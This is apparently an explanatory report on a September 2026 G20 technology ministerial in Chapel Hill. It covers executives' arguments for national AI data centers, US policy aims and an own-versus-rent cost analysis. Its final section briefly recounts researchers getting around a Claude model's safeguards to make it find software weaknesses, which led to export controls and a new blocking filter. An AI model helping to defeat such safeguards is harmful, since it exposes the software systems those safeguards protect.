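# The September 2026 G20 meeting where technology executives pressed for data centers and disagreed on AI risk

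## The meeting in Chapel Hill, its hosts and its speakers

The G20 Innovation Ministerial brought together technology and trade ministers from the world's largest economies on September 1 and 2, 2026, at the Carolina Inn, a hotel next to the University of North Carolina in Chapel Hill. The United States hosted the meeting, and its officials gave much of the program to American technology executives, among them Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both men urged the ministers to adopt artificial intelligence (AI). Hürriyet Daily News, in *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*, reported that Huang wanted every country to build its own AI infrastructure, while Altman thought countries could rent it. It also reported that Altman was more willing than Huang to call worry about AI justified. The ministers closed with a consensus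 statement and a set of non-binding principles, the Carolina Principles, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

### What the G20 is and what its ministers can decide

The Group of Twenty, or G20, is a forum where the governments of large advanced and emerging economies discuss economic policy. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Together they account for about 85% of world output and 75% of international trade, according to Australia's foreign ministry. The forum began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. National leaders have held a yearly summit since 2008, and their ministers meet separately during the year.

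A G20 meeting cannot make law. The group has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat, and it decides by consensus, according to the South African Presidency's (2025) review of its work. A ministerial can therefore produce only a text that every delegation accepts, and each government then decides whether to act on it. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, argued that such texts still matter because governments cite the agreed wording when they act at home. That is plausible, but members have a weak record of following through. Sidiropoulos (2025), in *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, noted that South Africa's review found members failing to carry out their commitments when they faced no immediate crisis.

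The United States hosted the meeting because it held the G20 presidency, which passes to a different member each year. The 2026 term opened the second round of the rotation, according to SAIIA, a South African research institute. On the day the term began, the US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) set out three themes for the year: limiting regulatory burdens, secure and affordable energy, and new technologies. The other delegations therefore had nine months' notice of the position that American officials took on AI in Chapel Hill. The term is due to end with a leaders' summit on December 14 and 15 at Trump National Doral, the president's resort in Miami, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation* reported.

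The American G20 presidency broke with custom in other ways. The United States had boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and President Donald Trump then announced that South Africa would not be welcome in 2026. James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations, writing alongside Sidiropoulos, noted that Washington had dropped subjects including climate change, debt and development, and had invited Poland. The local television station ABC11 reported in *G20 Innovation Ministerial brings global leaders to NC; here's what to know* (2026) that 19 countries and two regional bodies were expected at the Chapel Hill meeting. That number fits a list with South Africa taken off and Poland added.

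If so, the consensus in Chapel Hill was only among the governments that the host had chosen to invite. There was a partial precedent in Johannesburg, where the other members had adopted a declaration without the Americans. Sidiropoulos read this as showing that an absent member has no veto. But the Americans had chosen to stay away, while South Africa had no choice about its absence from Chapel Hill.

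### Compute, data centers and frontier models

Much of what the executives asked for concerned compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model from data, and running a model means using it to answer questions or do work. Specialized chips, such as those Nvidia sells, supply most of this capacity. They sit in data centers, buildings full of computers with their own power supply and cooling. The industry usually gives a data center's size in megawatts, a unit of electrical power, because the electricity a site can draw limits how many chips it can run. The United States has roughly 4,000 data centers, and developers are planning or building more than 3,000 others, according to Associated Press figures cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build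 frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time and need a great deal of compute both to train and to serve users.

### The two days

The hosts had planned the first day for technology and digital ministers and the second for commerce and trade ministers, according to Allen (2026), in *Lutnick to host Altman, Huang at G20 Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill*. Ministers from Japan, South Korea, India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia were among those expected. A different American was in charge each day.

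Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), led the program on Tuesday, September 1. He told the delegations that they did not need a wholly new set of AI regulations and should save new rules for truly novel situations, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). China's science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, attended.

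The outside speakers that day all appeared by video. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, spoke first. ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial talks spotlight AI, data centers* (2026) reports his warning that power would fall well short of demand the following year. He also criticized the European Union's technology rules. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, asked countries not to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI from outside the government, opposed creating a new AI regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, departed from what the hosts had come to promote. Insurance Journal reported that he called on the G20 officials to set up safety tests for AI systems.

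On Wednesday, September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took over with a series of "fireside chats", or informal interviews on stage. Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* gave the planned order that morning:

- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, over breakfast
- Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models
- Sam Altman of OpenAI, at lunch
- Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir

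Reports from the day are consistent with this plan, though they cover only part of it. Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* placed Huang earlier in the day than Altman. ABC11's *Policymakers, tech leaders discuss AI growth, workforce needs at G20 event* (2026) included remarks by Brown, who ranked the current industrial build-out above that of the railroads in the 1800s. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, listed Karp among the people Lutnick interviewed and cited his remark to reporters that countries that regulate AI to protect themselves are hurt by doing so. A few hundred demonstrators marched outside that morning.

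Huang left Nvidia's top post on November 12, 2026, and returned to it on November 23, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

The coverage mentions some well-known people who did not speak. Brown appeared for Anthropic, not its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentioned Amodei only as background, for his changing forecasts about jobs and his view that the public does not trust AI. Hürriyet Daily News mentioned Microsoft founder Bill Gates only as one of those calling for ways to govern the industry. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos was not among the reported speakers.

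Every company on the reported program was American or American-owned. Lutnick told Axios that he had filled the day with "the great American technologists of our time" and that part of his job was to make American technology succeed abroad. The ministers heard speakers disagree on subjects such as safety testing, but all within one country's industry. No reported speaker ran a European, Indian or Chinese AI company, or one whose business was to compete with the Americans in the room.

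### What the United States wanted from the meeting

A White House official told Reuters before the meeting that Washington's main aim was to discourage other governments from creating new bodies to regulate AI. Bloomberg had reported that the Carolina Principles would include a commitment of this kind, and Kratsios reposted that report, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

As Stan pointed out, the Americans were asking countries not to set up bodies that could write AI rules, rather than proposing rules of their own. A government that agreed could still apply its existing law. Drug regulators could continue to judge medical software and transport agencies driverless cars, an approach usually called sector-specific regulation. Sacks relied on this in his address when he spoke of "a thicket of laws" that already apply to AI. But the government would give up having an agency responsible for AI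 as such, including risks that fall between existing agencies or that come from a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use. Whether that is a serious loss depends on how large those risks are, and the speakers disagreed about that.

Some other governments came to the meeting with positions different from the American one. The European Union already had a general AI law in force, and Canada had signaled before the meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation against public trust and safety, according to Stan. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Chris McDonald, Britain's minister for science, innovation and investment, said in Chapel Hill that the task was to be "practical, pragmatic" and not an evangelist for the technology.

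The meeting also had a commercial aim. Insurance Journal reported that the American goals largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, which stand to lose money if governments slow the release of new models or require changes to them. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the publication that the growing strength of Chinese open-weight models had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries using American technology. Lutnick and his guests promoted light rules and American sales together, though these are separate goals. The International Trade Administration's *Media Advisory* (2026) also listed strengthening public support for AI and other emerging technologies as a purpose, which is unusual for a meeting between governments.

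The American position was also less settled than the advice to ministers against new oversight bodies suggested. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* reports that the White House had finished but not published a framework for government review of some frontier models before their public release. It also reports that officials were still debating a new AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. In June the administration had temporarily put controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, though Lutnick told Axios that this was a one-off and that he expected the government to take a lighter approach.

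### Commerce and the White House science office

Some of that uncertainty was about who was in charge. Axios reported during the meeting that the two co-hosts, the Commerce Department and OSTP, were competing for influence over the administration's AI policy. Commerce has more formal authority because it contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI companies on testing. OSTP has no comparable regulatory powers, and an unnamed source described its staff to Axios as "thinkers".

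A White House spokesperson called the report "fake news" and said Commerce and OSTP were leading the summit together. Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team."

The evidence for a rivalry is suggestive but thin. The program was split, but technology ministers came on one day and trade ministers on the other, which could explain it. On Tuesday, when all of Kratsios's guests appeared by video, Lutnick said he had wanted guests "only in person" and was dismissive of people who offer to come on video, but he did not mention Kratsios. The rest of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, who contradicted each other about Musk. One told Axios that Musk would have traveled to Chapel Hill if the two offices had coordinated better. Another replied that Musk had been listed as a virtual speaker for three weeks and that his own team had chosen the format each time. Gizmodo also reported a divide,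 but it relied on Axios's reporting and added no new sources.

On August 31, the day before the meeting, Trump attacked opponents of data centers in a social media post. A source told Axios that officials then planned to keep the topic out of the summit because it had become a flashpoint in the midterm elections and Chinese representatives would be listening. Kratsios raised it anyway in his conversation with Musk. Afterwards he told reporters that whether to accept a data center was "a community decision", and that the sites could benefit a community if their operators supplied their own power. He presented this as the president's view.

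If there was such a plan, it did not last through the second day, when Commerce ran the program. On Wednesday Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the ministers to build AI infrastructure, and Brown spoke about the promise by Anthropic and other laboratories to bring their own power supply, according to ABC11. Altman said in his conversation with Lutnick that the world would need much more infrastructure to keep AI cheap.

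## Huang's argument that AI is infrastructure every country must build

On September 2, Jensen Huang told the ministers that AI is infrastructure, "just as it's water, roads, electricity, the internet", and that every country needs to build it to support its own economy. He described data centers as "digital intellectual capacity" for a country's researchers, students and industries, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nvidia Boss Presses G20 Ministers to Build AI Infrastructure* (2026). He said the worst outcome was to fail to take advantage of AI and be "left behind".

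Huang was speaking in an interview and did not set the argument out formally. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI is infrastructure of the same kind as water, roads, electricity and the internet.
2. An economy that does without AI falls behind those that use it.
3. Falling behind is the worst thing that can happen to a country as AI spreads.
4. A country has to build its infrastructure at home.
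5. Every country must therefore build AI infrastructure.

Huang warned that countries would fall behind if they didn't use AI, but he concluded that they must build AI infrastructure. A country could avoid falling behind by using AI that runs abroad, unless infrastructure has to be at home. Most of the argument therefore depends on this fourth premise, which Huang never stated outright. The main reason he gave for it was the comparison with water and roads.

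Huang's third premise is stronger than he needed, because falling behind only has to be bad enough to justify the spending. The premise is also hard to defend if taken literally, since a country might instead borrow heavily for data centers that then stand idle, or suffer serious harm from AI itself. Huang did not compare these outcomes.

Huang gave his best-known support for the second premise in Washington in December 2025. He said that Britain had invented electricity but the United States applied it faster and more widely, and that "whoever applies the technology first and most wins that industrial revolution" (Center for Strategic and International Studies, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025). The history is loose, but it illustrates why use might matter more than invention. It gives less support to building AI infrastructure at home. American factories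 needed American power stations because nobody could send electricity across the Atlantic, whereas an American company today can use a model running in Britain.

Huang also asked less of the ministers than "every country must build" suggests. *黄仁勋G20布道“AI经济学* (2026), the fullest account of the talk, from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), reports him saying that a country did not have to win in every part of the AI industry and could choose where to invest. But he said it needed at least enough AI infrastructure of its own and the ability to apply AI. He did not say how much was enough, so the requirement could mean anything from a few thousand chips for universities and public services to a campus that draws as much power as a city.

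### Earlier versions of the argument

Huang has argued for national AI since at least February 2024, when he told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, according to NVIDIA's blog. Taipei Times (2024) quoted a blunter version: "You cannot allow that to be done by other people." Later that year he advised India to "manufacture its own AI" and to stop exporting data only to import intelligence, Outlook Business noted in its coverage of the Chapel Hill meeting.

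His reasons in Dubai were largely cultural. He argued that a country's data holds its language, history and common sense, and that a developing country should start by turning these into its own language model. "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard," he said. In Chapel Hill he spoke mainly about economic growth. He put the price of AI infrastructure there at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt.

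The two statements do not contradict each other, because they concern projects of very different sizes. But adapting a model to a national language takes a small fraction of a gigawatt, so the older, cultural argument supports only the smaller project, not building on the scale that Huang now describes.

### The five layers, and which of them can cross a border

Huang divides the AI industry into a "five-layer cake", with energy at the bottom and applications at the top. He used the image in Washington in December 2025 and again in January 2026 at Davos, where he said the construction under way was the largest infrastructure buildout in human history, according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he describes chips and computing equipment as "the layer that I live in". The last column below shows whether a country can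 import each layer, a distinction that Huang did not make but that bears directly on his conclusion.

| Layer | What it contains | Can a country import it? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Power plants and grid connections | Only from neighboring grids; a data center needs power where it stands |
| Chips | Processors and the systems built from them | Yes, and nearly every country does |
| Infrastructure | Land, data centers, and the software and finance behind them | The building stays put, but people abroad can use its output |
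| Models | Trained systems such as Claude or Gemini | Yes, over the internet or, for open-weight models, by download |
| Applications | Uses in hospitals, factories, schools and so on | The software, yes; fitting it to local work happens at home |

A data center has to be close to its energy supply, but that does not settle which country should have the data center. The top layer most clearly has to be local, because somebody has to fit AI to a country's own hospitals, courts and firms. Huang seems to agree. According to 财联社, he told the ministers that the most important thing was for each country to spread AI through its own industries. He added that no country or company could outsource all of its intelligence, because even a very capable model must be given the context, goals and access that a particular job requires. That is a good reason to keep expertise and data at home, but a weaker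 reason to keep the chips there.

His own comparison of the United States and China also suggests that countries should specialize. In Washington, he said the United States was generations ahead in chips and about six months ahead in frontier models, while China had twice the energy, built much faster and was well ahead in open-source models. If neither country leads in every layer, a mid-sized economy has even less reason to try to lead in all of them.

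### How far the comparison with roads and power holds

AI most resembles infrastructure in how widely it can be used. AI models already handle text, images, proteins and robot movements, and Huang is right that they could be useful in almost every industry. But a country does not have to produce a technology just because it is widely used. Nearly every economy depends on passenger aircraft and office software, and most countries import both.

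AI infrastructure also has the high upfront cost of a dam or a railway. Huang told the ministers that people used to consider a $25 billion chip factory an enormous investment, and that one gigawatt of AI infrastructure now costs about twice as much. His estimate may be high for some designs. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Amazon's 1.1-gigawatt data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. That site uses Amazon's own chips, which may explain part of the difference.

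High fixed costs, however, are usually a reason to share a facility among as many users as possible, so they do not clearly favor building in every country. A village shares a water main because a second one would be wasteful, and several countries might share a data center for the same reason. The case for sharing is even stronger for models, since a developer pays for training once and can then serve users anywhere. Compute is also easier to buy in small amounts than a railway, since half a data center can do half the work while half a railway line may be useless.

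The comparison is weakest on whether the infrastructure has to be nearby. Water and roads are useful only where they are, and electricity travels only as far as the grid allows. An AI model's output is data, so someone in Jakarta can send a question to a data center in Virginia and read the answer a few seconds later.

The internet, the last item on Huang's list, has both kinds of infrastructure. Each country needed cables and mobile masts within its borders, but much of what people do online, such as search, video and cloud storage, has long run in data centers abroad. Countries still gained a great deal from the internet. AI data centers look more like those foreign data centers than like cables and masts.

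Some uses do need capacity nearby. A machine that must react in milliseconds cannot wait for a distant server, though cars and robots usually carry their own chips for that reason. Some laws forbid sending medical or security records abroad. A government may also worry that a foreign supplier, or the supplier's government, will cut off the service, and the American controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made this worry less hypothetical. These are reasons to have some compute at home for particular purposes, but they don't establish how much a country needs or whether it should own or rent it.

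### How long a chip lasts

Roads and power lines also last much longer than chips. A power line commonly lasts forty years or more, and a road can stay in use for generations with regular resurfacing. A data center's land, building and power connection may last for decades, but its chips, usually the largest cost, do not.

AI chips may nonetheless stay useful longer than skeptics expected. In May 2026 Huang said that graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells, were "rising in price faster than good wine" four or five years after their sale, according to a transcript from the Milken Institute (2026). In August an executive at the investment firm KKR told CNBC (2026) that Nvidia's A100 chips were still in heavy use and earning revenue after six or seven years. Both men had a stake in the chips lasting, but their claims are plausible because an older chip can do more useful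 work as developers make models more efficient.

Those resale prices also reflect a shortage and could fall quickly if supply caught up. Huang himself warned the ministers that computing infrastructure could become obsolete when model designs change, although he was arguing against specialized chips in particular.

A country's share of the world's AI compute can also shrink while its chips still work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a country that held 3% of it at the start of that year and bought nothing more would have held 1% by the end. A hospital service that ran well on those chips in January would still run in December. But a country that wants to train frontier models would have to keep buying compute at roughly the pace of the largest companies, whereas it can build a road and then mostly maintain it.

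### Whether demand will outrun gains in efficiency

Sam Altman supported the build-out because he thought the world would need more infrastructure. He told Lutnick that this need would remain "even with great gains in efficiency", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Altman did not claim that each country had to build the infrastructure on its own soil, and he said that some would choose to rent.

The efficiency gains are large. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year, since 2023. A summary of that work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), found that it fell about six times faster than the cost of computing power. Better models and software therefore seem to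 account for much of the decline.

The rate varies a lot with the test. In one example from the summary, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a PhD-level science exam in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for about 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold drop. At the average rate, the price would have fallen less than 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviewed earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold per year.

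Companies have been adding capacity rapidly over the same period. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. The agent figure accounts for memory and how quickly chips exchange data.

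Companies can need more chips even as each result takes less computing, if buyers respond strongly enough to lower prices. Economists call this response the price elasticity of demand. Suppose the amount of AI people use varies with its price *p* as *p*<sup>−ε</sup>, where ε is the elasticity. Total spending is price times quantity, so it varies as *p*<sup>1−ε</sup>. If ε is 1.2, a tenfold fall in price raises use about 16-fold and total spending by about 60%. If ε is 0.8, the same fall raises use only about sixfold and cuts spending by more than a third. If the price falls because each result needs less compute, demand for compute rises or falls with spending.

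The first case is known as the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* applies the idea to AI. Many jobs, such as reading every scientific paper on a topic, need only an adequate model that someone can afford to run thousands of times. A low price might lead many people to buy that work, which nobody buys at a high price.

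Buyers have also been using the savings to get more computation for each task. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from more than 21,000 posted prices for AI services and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points, or roughly half, per year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, and their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that companies charge for, grew faster than the price per token fell.

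Zhu's result and a 13-fold annual drop seem hard to reconcile because the two studies measure different things. Roodman measured the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, which matters to a buyer content with last year's performance. Zhu's count per task also captures the effect of models doing more work to produce an answer. Many buyers evidently prefer the better answer to the saving, and Altman's claim depends on this behavior.

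The evidence so far supports him. Costs have fallen quickly, capacity has grown quickly, and Epoch AI still says demand for AI chips exceeds supply. *黄仁勋G20放话：英伟达今年在美投入近万亿美元* (网易科技, 2026), from the Chinese company NetEase, reported that Tom Brown of Anthropic called data centers the bottleneck on Anthropic's progress and complained of shortages of power and labor.

Capacity reflects companies' sales forecasts as well as customer demand, and some of Huang's numbers are hard to take literally. In May he said that AI's computing needs had grown 1,000-fold in two years and that 100 times as many people wanted to use it, a combined 100,000-fold increase. If the stock of chips triples each year, it grows ninefold in two years. Adding a 13-fold annual efficiency gain would bring the increase to only about 1,500-fold, and the overlap between those two figures would lower it further.

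He gave the ministers a more modest forecast of about 100 gigawatts of AI infrastructure built by the end of the decade, which would cost $5 trillion to $6 trillion by his own cost estimate. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *G20创新部长会达成Carolina Principles轻监管框架，黄仁勋称AI是国家级基础设施* (2026), compared the forecast with one from the International Energy Agency, which expects the electricity use of all data centers to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Running continuously, 100 gigawatts of infrastructure would use about 876 terawatt-hours a year. The agency's projected increase of 465 terawatt-hours would be enough only if the new sites ran at little more than half their capacity, so Huang's forecast is probably too high.

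Even if Huang and Altman are right about the total, it does not follow that every country should build data centers. When power is scarce, the cheapest plan for the world may be to put them where electricity is plentiful and send the results elsewhere. Elon Musk, who had warned the ministers about a power shortage, estimated it at roughly 15 gigawatts in 2027, 虎嗅网 reported. A shortage like that gives countries with spare power a reason to build and other countries a reason to hesitate.

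### The $1 trillion statement

网易科技 and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that drew on Reuters, reported that Huang promised in Chapel Hill that Nvidia would invest nearly $1 trillion in American infrastructure in 2026. Both said he credited American regulation and energy policy.

Huang's words, as ABC11 quoted them, were less definite. While talking about jobs in chip factories, computer plants and data centers, he said that "we're going to invest close to $1 trillion" during the year, but he did not say that "we" meant Nvidia. He began to say that the money would go into the world's infrastructure, then changed this to U.S. infrastructure.

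Nvidia could hardly spend that much by itself. In August, Huang went on CNBC to announce an investment program that relied on other firms' capital. The interviewer put Nvidia's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, at $200 billion.

The figure makes more sense as spending by the whole industry, and it is almost certainly not a promise by Nvidia alone. In other interviews, Huang has spoken of a trillion dollars a year going into energy, chips, data centers and AI models together. If he meant the same thing in Chapel Hill, he was describing spending by many companies, including the large cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

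The build-out is also straining the finances of the cloud companies that pay for much of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Growth would then depend more on borrowing and outside investors, or on new kinds of customer.

### What Nvidia stands to gain

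Governments are one such customer, and Nvidia would benefit more than any other company if they followed Huang's advice. Its chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest. The week before the meeting, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow 70% in its next fiscal year, NetEase Tech reported.

National buyers would also make Nvidia less dependent on a small group of customers. Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of them design chips that compete with Nvidia's, which few governments can do. Nvidia was at the center of Washington's effort to sell American technology abroad, according to Benzinga's *US to Tell G20* (2026).

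Describing AI as infrastructure also helps Nvidia with investors. In August, three weeks before the Chapel Hill meeting, Huang announced partnerships with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI construction. He told CNBC that the computer was now part of the infrastructure "like electricity, like the internet", that every country would build it, and that Nvidia's systems had become an "investable asset". Lenders give long-term financing to roads and power plants because they expect them to hold their value. If lenders come to see chips the same way, Nvidia's customers can borrow more to buy them. Earlier in the year, Huang had cited estimates of $85 trillion of investment over 15 years, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO says AI boom is fueling the 'largest' infrastructure buildout* (2026).

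Huang's financial interest does not make his argument wrong. A company can profit from good advice, and he knows the economics of data centers better than most of the people he was addressing. But he would have much the same reason to recommend building whether or not it suited a given country, so his recommendation is weak evidence, and the argument has to be judged on its premises. His interest is also a reason for a finance ministry to check certain claims first: whether the country needs to build at home, how much it should build, how long the equipment will last and which chips it should buy.

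Huang urged the ministers to avoid hardware that was too specialized, because a change in model design could make it obsolete. 虎嗅网 called this an advertisement for Nvidia's general-purpose GPUs. Flexible chips do reduce that risk, but Google, one of the industry's most sophisticated buyers, has judged it worth taking and relies heavily on its own more specialized chips, known as TPUs. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the TPUs shipped by Google's supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

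虎嗅网 also argued in Huang's favor that a country that buys all its AI from abroad may have to accept prices and technical standards set by others. The concern is fair, but a data center full of imported chips only partly addresses it, because the owner still depends on the supplier for replacements, software and permission to buy. In late November, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its AI chips must run software to verify each chip's location, so that export officials can audit them, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

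## Whether a country should own or rent computing power

Sam Altman treated using AI and hosting data centers as separate decisions. He told the ministers that using AI was "non-negotiable" and compared a country that refused it to one that had refused electricity a century ago. He left hosting up to them, saying that some countries would build data centers, others would rent capacity because they did not want the buildings at home, and he was happy with either, according to Noovo Info's *Les patrons américains de l’IA défendent une technologie incontournable au G20* (2026).

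The only reason Altman gave for renting was that a country might not want to host data centers. Reports of his talk don't mention him discussing which option costs less or what a country should do if its supplier stops serving it. He had less at stake than Huang in whether countries own or rent, because OpenAI sells the use of its models and can earn money wherever the chips are.

### What a country can control

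Governments that want to build often talk about sovereign compute, which means computing capacity that lies in a country and that its government or firms control. Control can mean at least four things here, and a country may have some of them without the others:

- **Location:** which country the data center stands in, and so whose courts can give orders about it.
- **Ownership:** who decides which users get the chips, and at what price.
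- **Chip supply:** who can sell, repair and replace the chips.
- **Access to models:** who can withdraw the AI model that people are using.

The table compares four common arrangements. It leaves out chip supply because almost every G20 member would depend on foreign suppliers in all four.

| Arrangement | Location | Ownership | Can a foreign company withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for ChatGPT or Claude over the internet | Usually abroad | Foreign | Yes |
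| Renting chips abroad to run an open-weight model | Abroad | Foreign | No, if the country keeps a copy |
| Using an American cloud company's data center at home | Home | Foreign | Depends on the model |
| Running an open-weight model in a state-owned data center | Home | Domestic | No |

Only the last arrangement is fully sovereign compute. The second gives a country no control over the machines, but the country could move its model to another provider within days if it found one with available chips.

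### When owning is cheaper

Whether owning or renting chips is cheaper depends on how much of the time they are in use. An owner pays for them even when they are idle, while someone renting by the hour pays only for the hours used.

Suppose a facility has *N* chips and costs *C* a year to own, counting capital, power and staff. A year has 8,760 hours. If the chips are busy for a fraction *u* of that time, renting the same hours at a price *p* per chip-hour would cost *N* × 8,760 × *u* × *p*. Setting this equal to *C* gives the break-even utilization:

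*u* = *C* / (*N* × 8,760 × *p*)

Owning is cheaper above that level and renting is cheaper below it.

A small national facility of 10 megawatts would hold 5,000 chips, allowing two kilowatts for each chip, including its share of other equipment and cooling. At the middle of Huang's range of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $550 million. This example assumes that $400 million pays for chips and other equipment that last five years, and $150 million for a building that lasts 20. It also assumes that the government borrows at 5%, electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and staff and maintenance cost $10 million a year.

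The yearly bill is then about $123 million: $92 million for equipment, $12 million for the building, $9 million for electricity and $10 million for staff and maintenance. That is $2.81 per chip-hour if the chips run all the time. If the government could rent similar chips for $4 an hour, owning would be cheaper if the chips were in use more than 70% of the time.

| Change to the example | Owning is cheaper above |
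|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Chips last three years | Never |
| Chips last seven years | 57% |
| Electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour | 68% |
| Electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour | 75% |
| Renting costs $3 per chip-hour | 94% |
| Renting costs $5 per chip-hour | 56% |

Chip life affects the choice between owning and renting far more than the price of power does. Doubling the electricity price raises the level of use at which owning becomes cheaper by five percentage points, while shortening chip life by two years makes renting cheaper even if the owned chips run constantly. Cheap power is therefore a weaker reason for a government to own chips than it may seem, although it can still determine where a company puts a very large site.

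Keeping chips busy 70% of the time is hard. A service that civil servants use for 50 hours a week keeps its chips busy 30% of the time. Researchers can keep chips much busier because they can queue long jobs to run overnight. A country might therefore own enough chips for its steady work and rent more for the peaks. Sharing a facility between countries would also help if their busy periods fell at different times.

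Huang's price may be too high for a facility like this. The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million (about $300 million), or roughly $55,000 per chip. That is half the figure in the example, but its chips are an older type that also rents for less. If the capital cost and the rental price both halve, the threshold rises to 81%, because staff and electricity costs don't fall.

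Whether owning is cheaper also depends on how the rental price changes over the life of the chips. If it started at $4 and fell by 20% a year, it would average about $2.69 over five years, and renting would be cheaper at any level of use. If it rose by 10% a year, the threshold would drop to about 58%. Huang's remark in May about old chips gaining value is consistent with rising rental prices, but he made it during a shortage.

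Large renters often can't pay by the hour. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to rent capacity from Colossus, a computing cluster belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). A renter with a fixed commitment like that pays for idle hours, as an owner does, so renting loses much of its flexibility. The comparison is then between the contract price and the cost of an owned chip-hour.

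### Renting and the export controls of June 2026

A country that rents computing power also risks having its service cut off. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two closely related models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defending computer systems. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

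The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and have it find weaknesses in software. Anthropic's tests later showed that several weaker models could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Access returned on July 1, after 19 days.

The order had come in a letter issued under Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). Less than three months later, he interviewed Altman and Huang in front of some of the governments whose citizens the order had shut out.

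Many of those governments took it as a warning. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI for the first time. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands were among those who called access to frontier models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) concluded that Europe needed enough compute to develop its own alternatives, and that American companies should not get all of it.

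But the order cut off access to models rather than computers. A government with its own data center would have lost Fable 5 on the same day as one without, because Anthropic does not distribute copies of the model. A government running an open-weight model on rented chips in Virginia could have kept using it. The episode is therefore weak evidence for building data centers and better evidence for having a second model ready.

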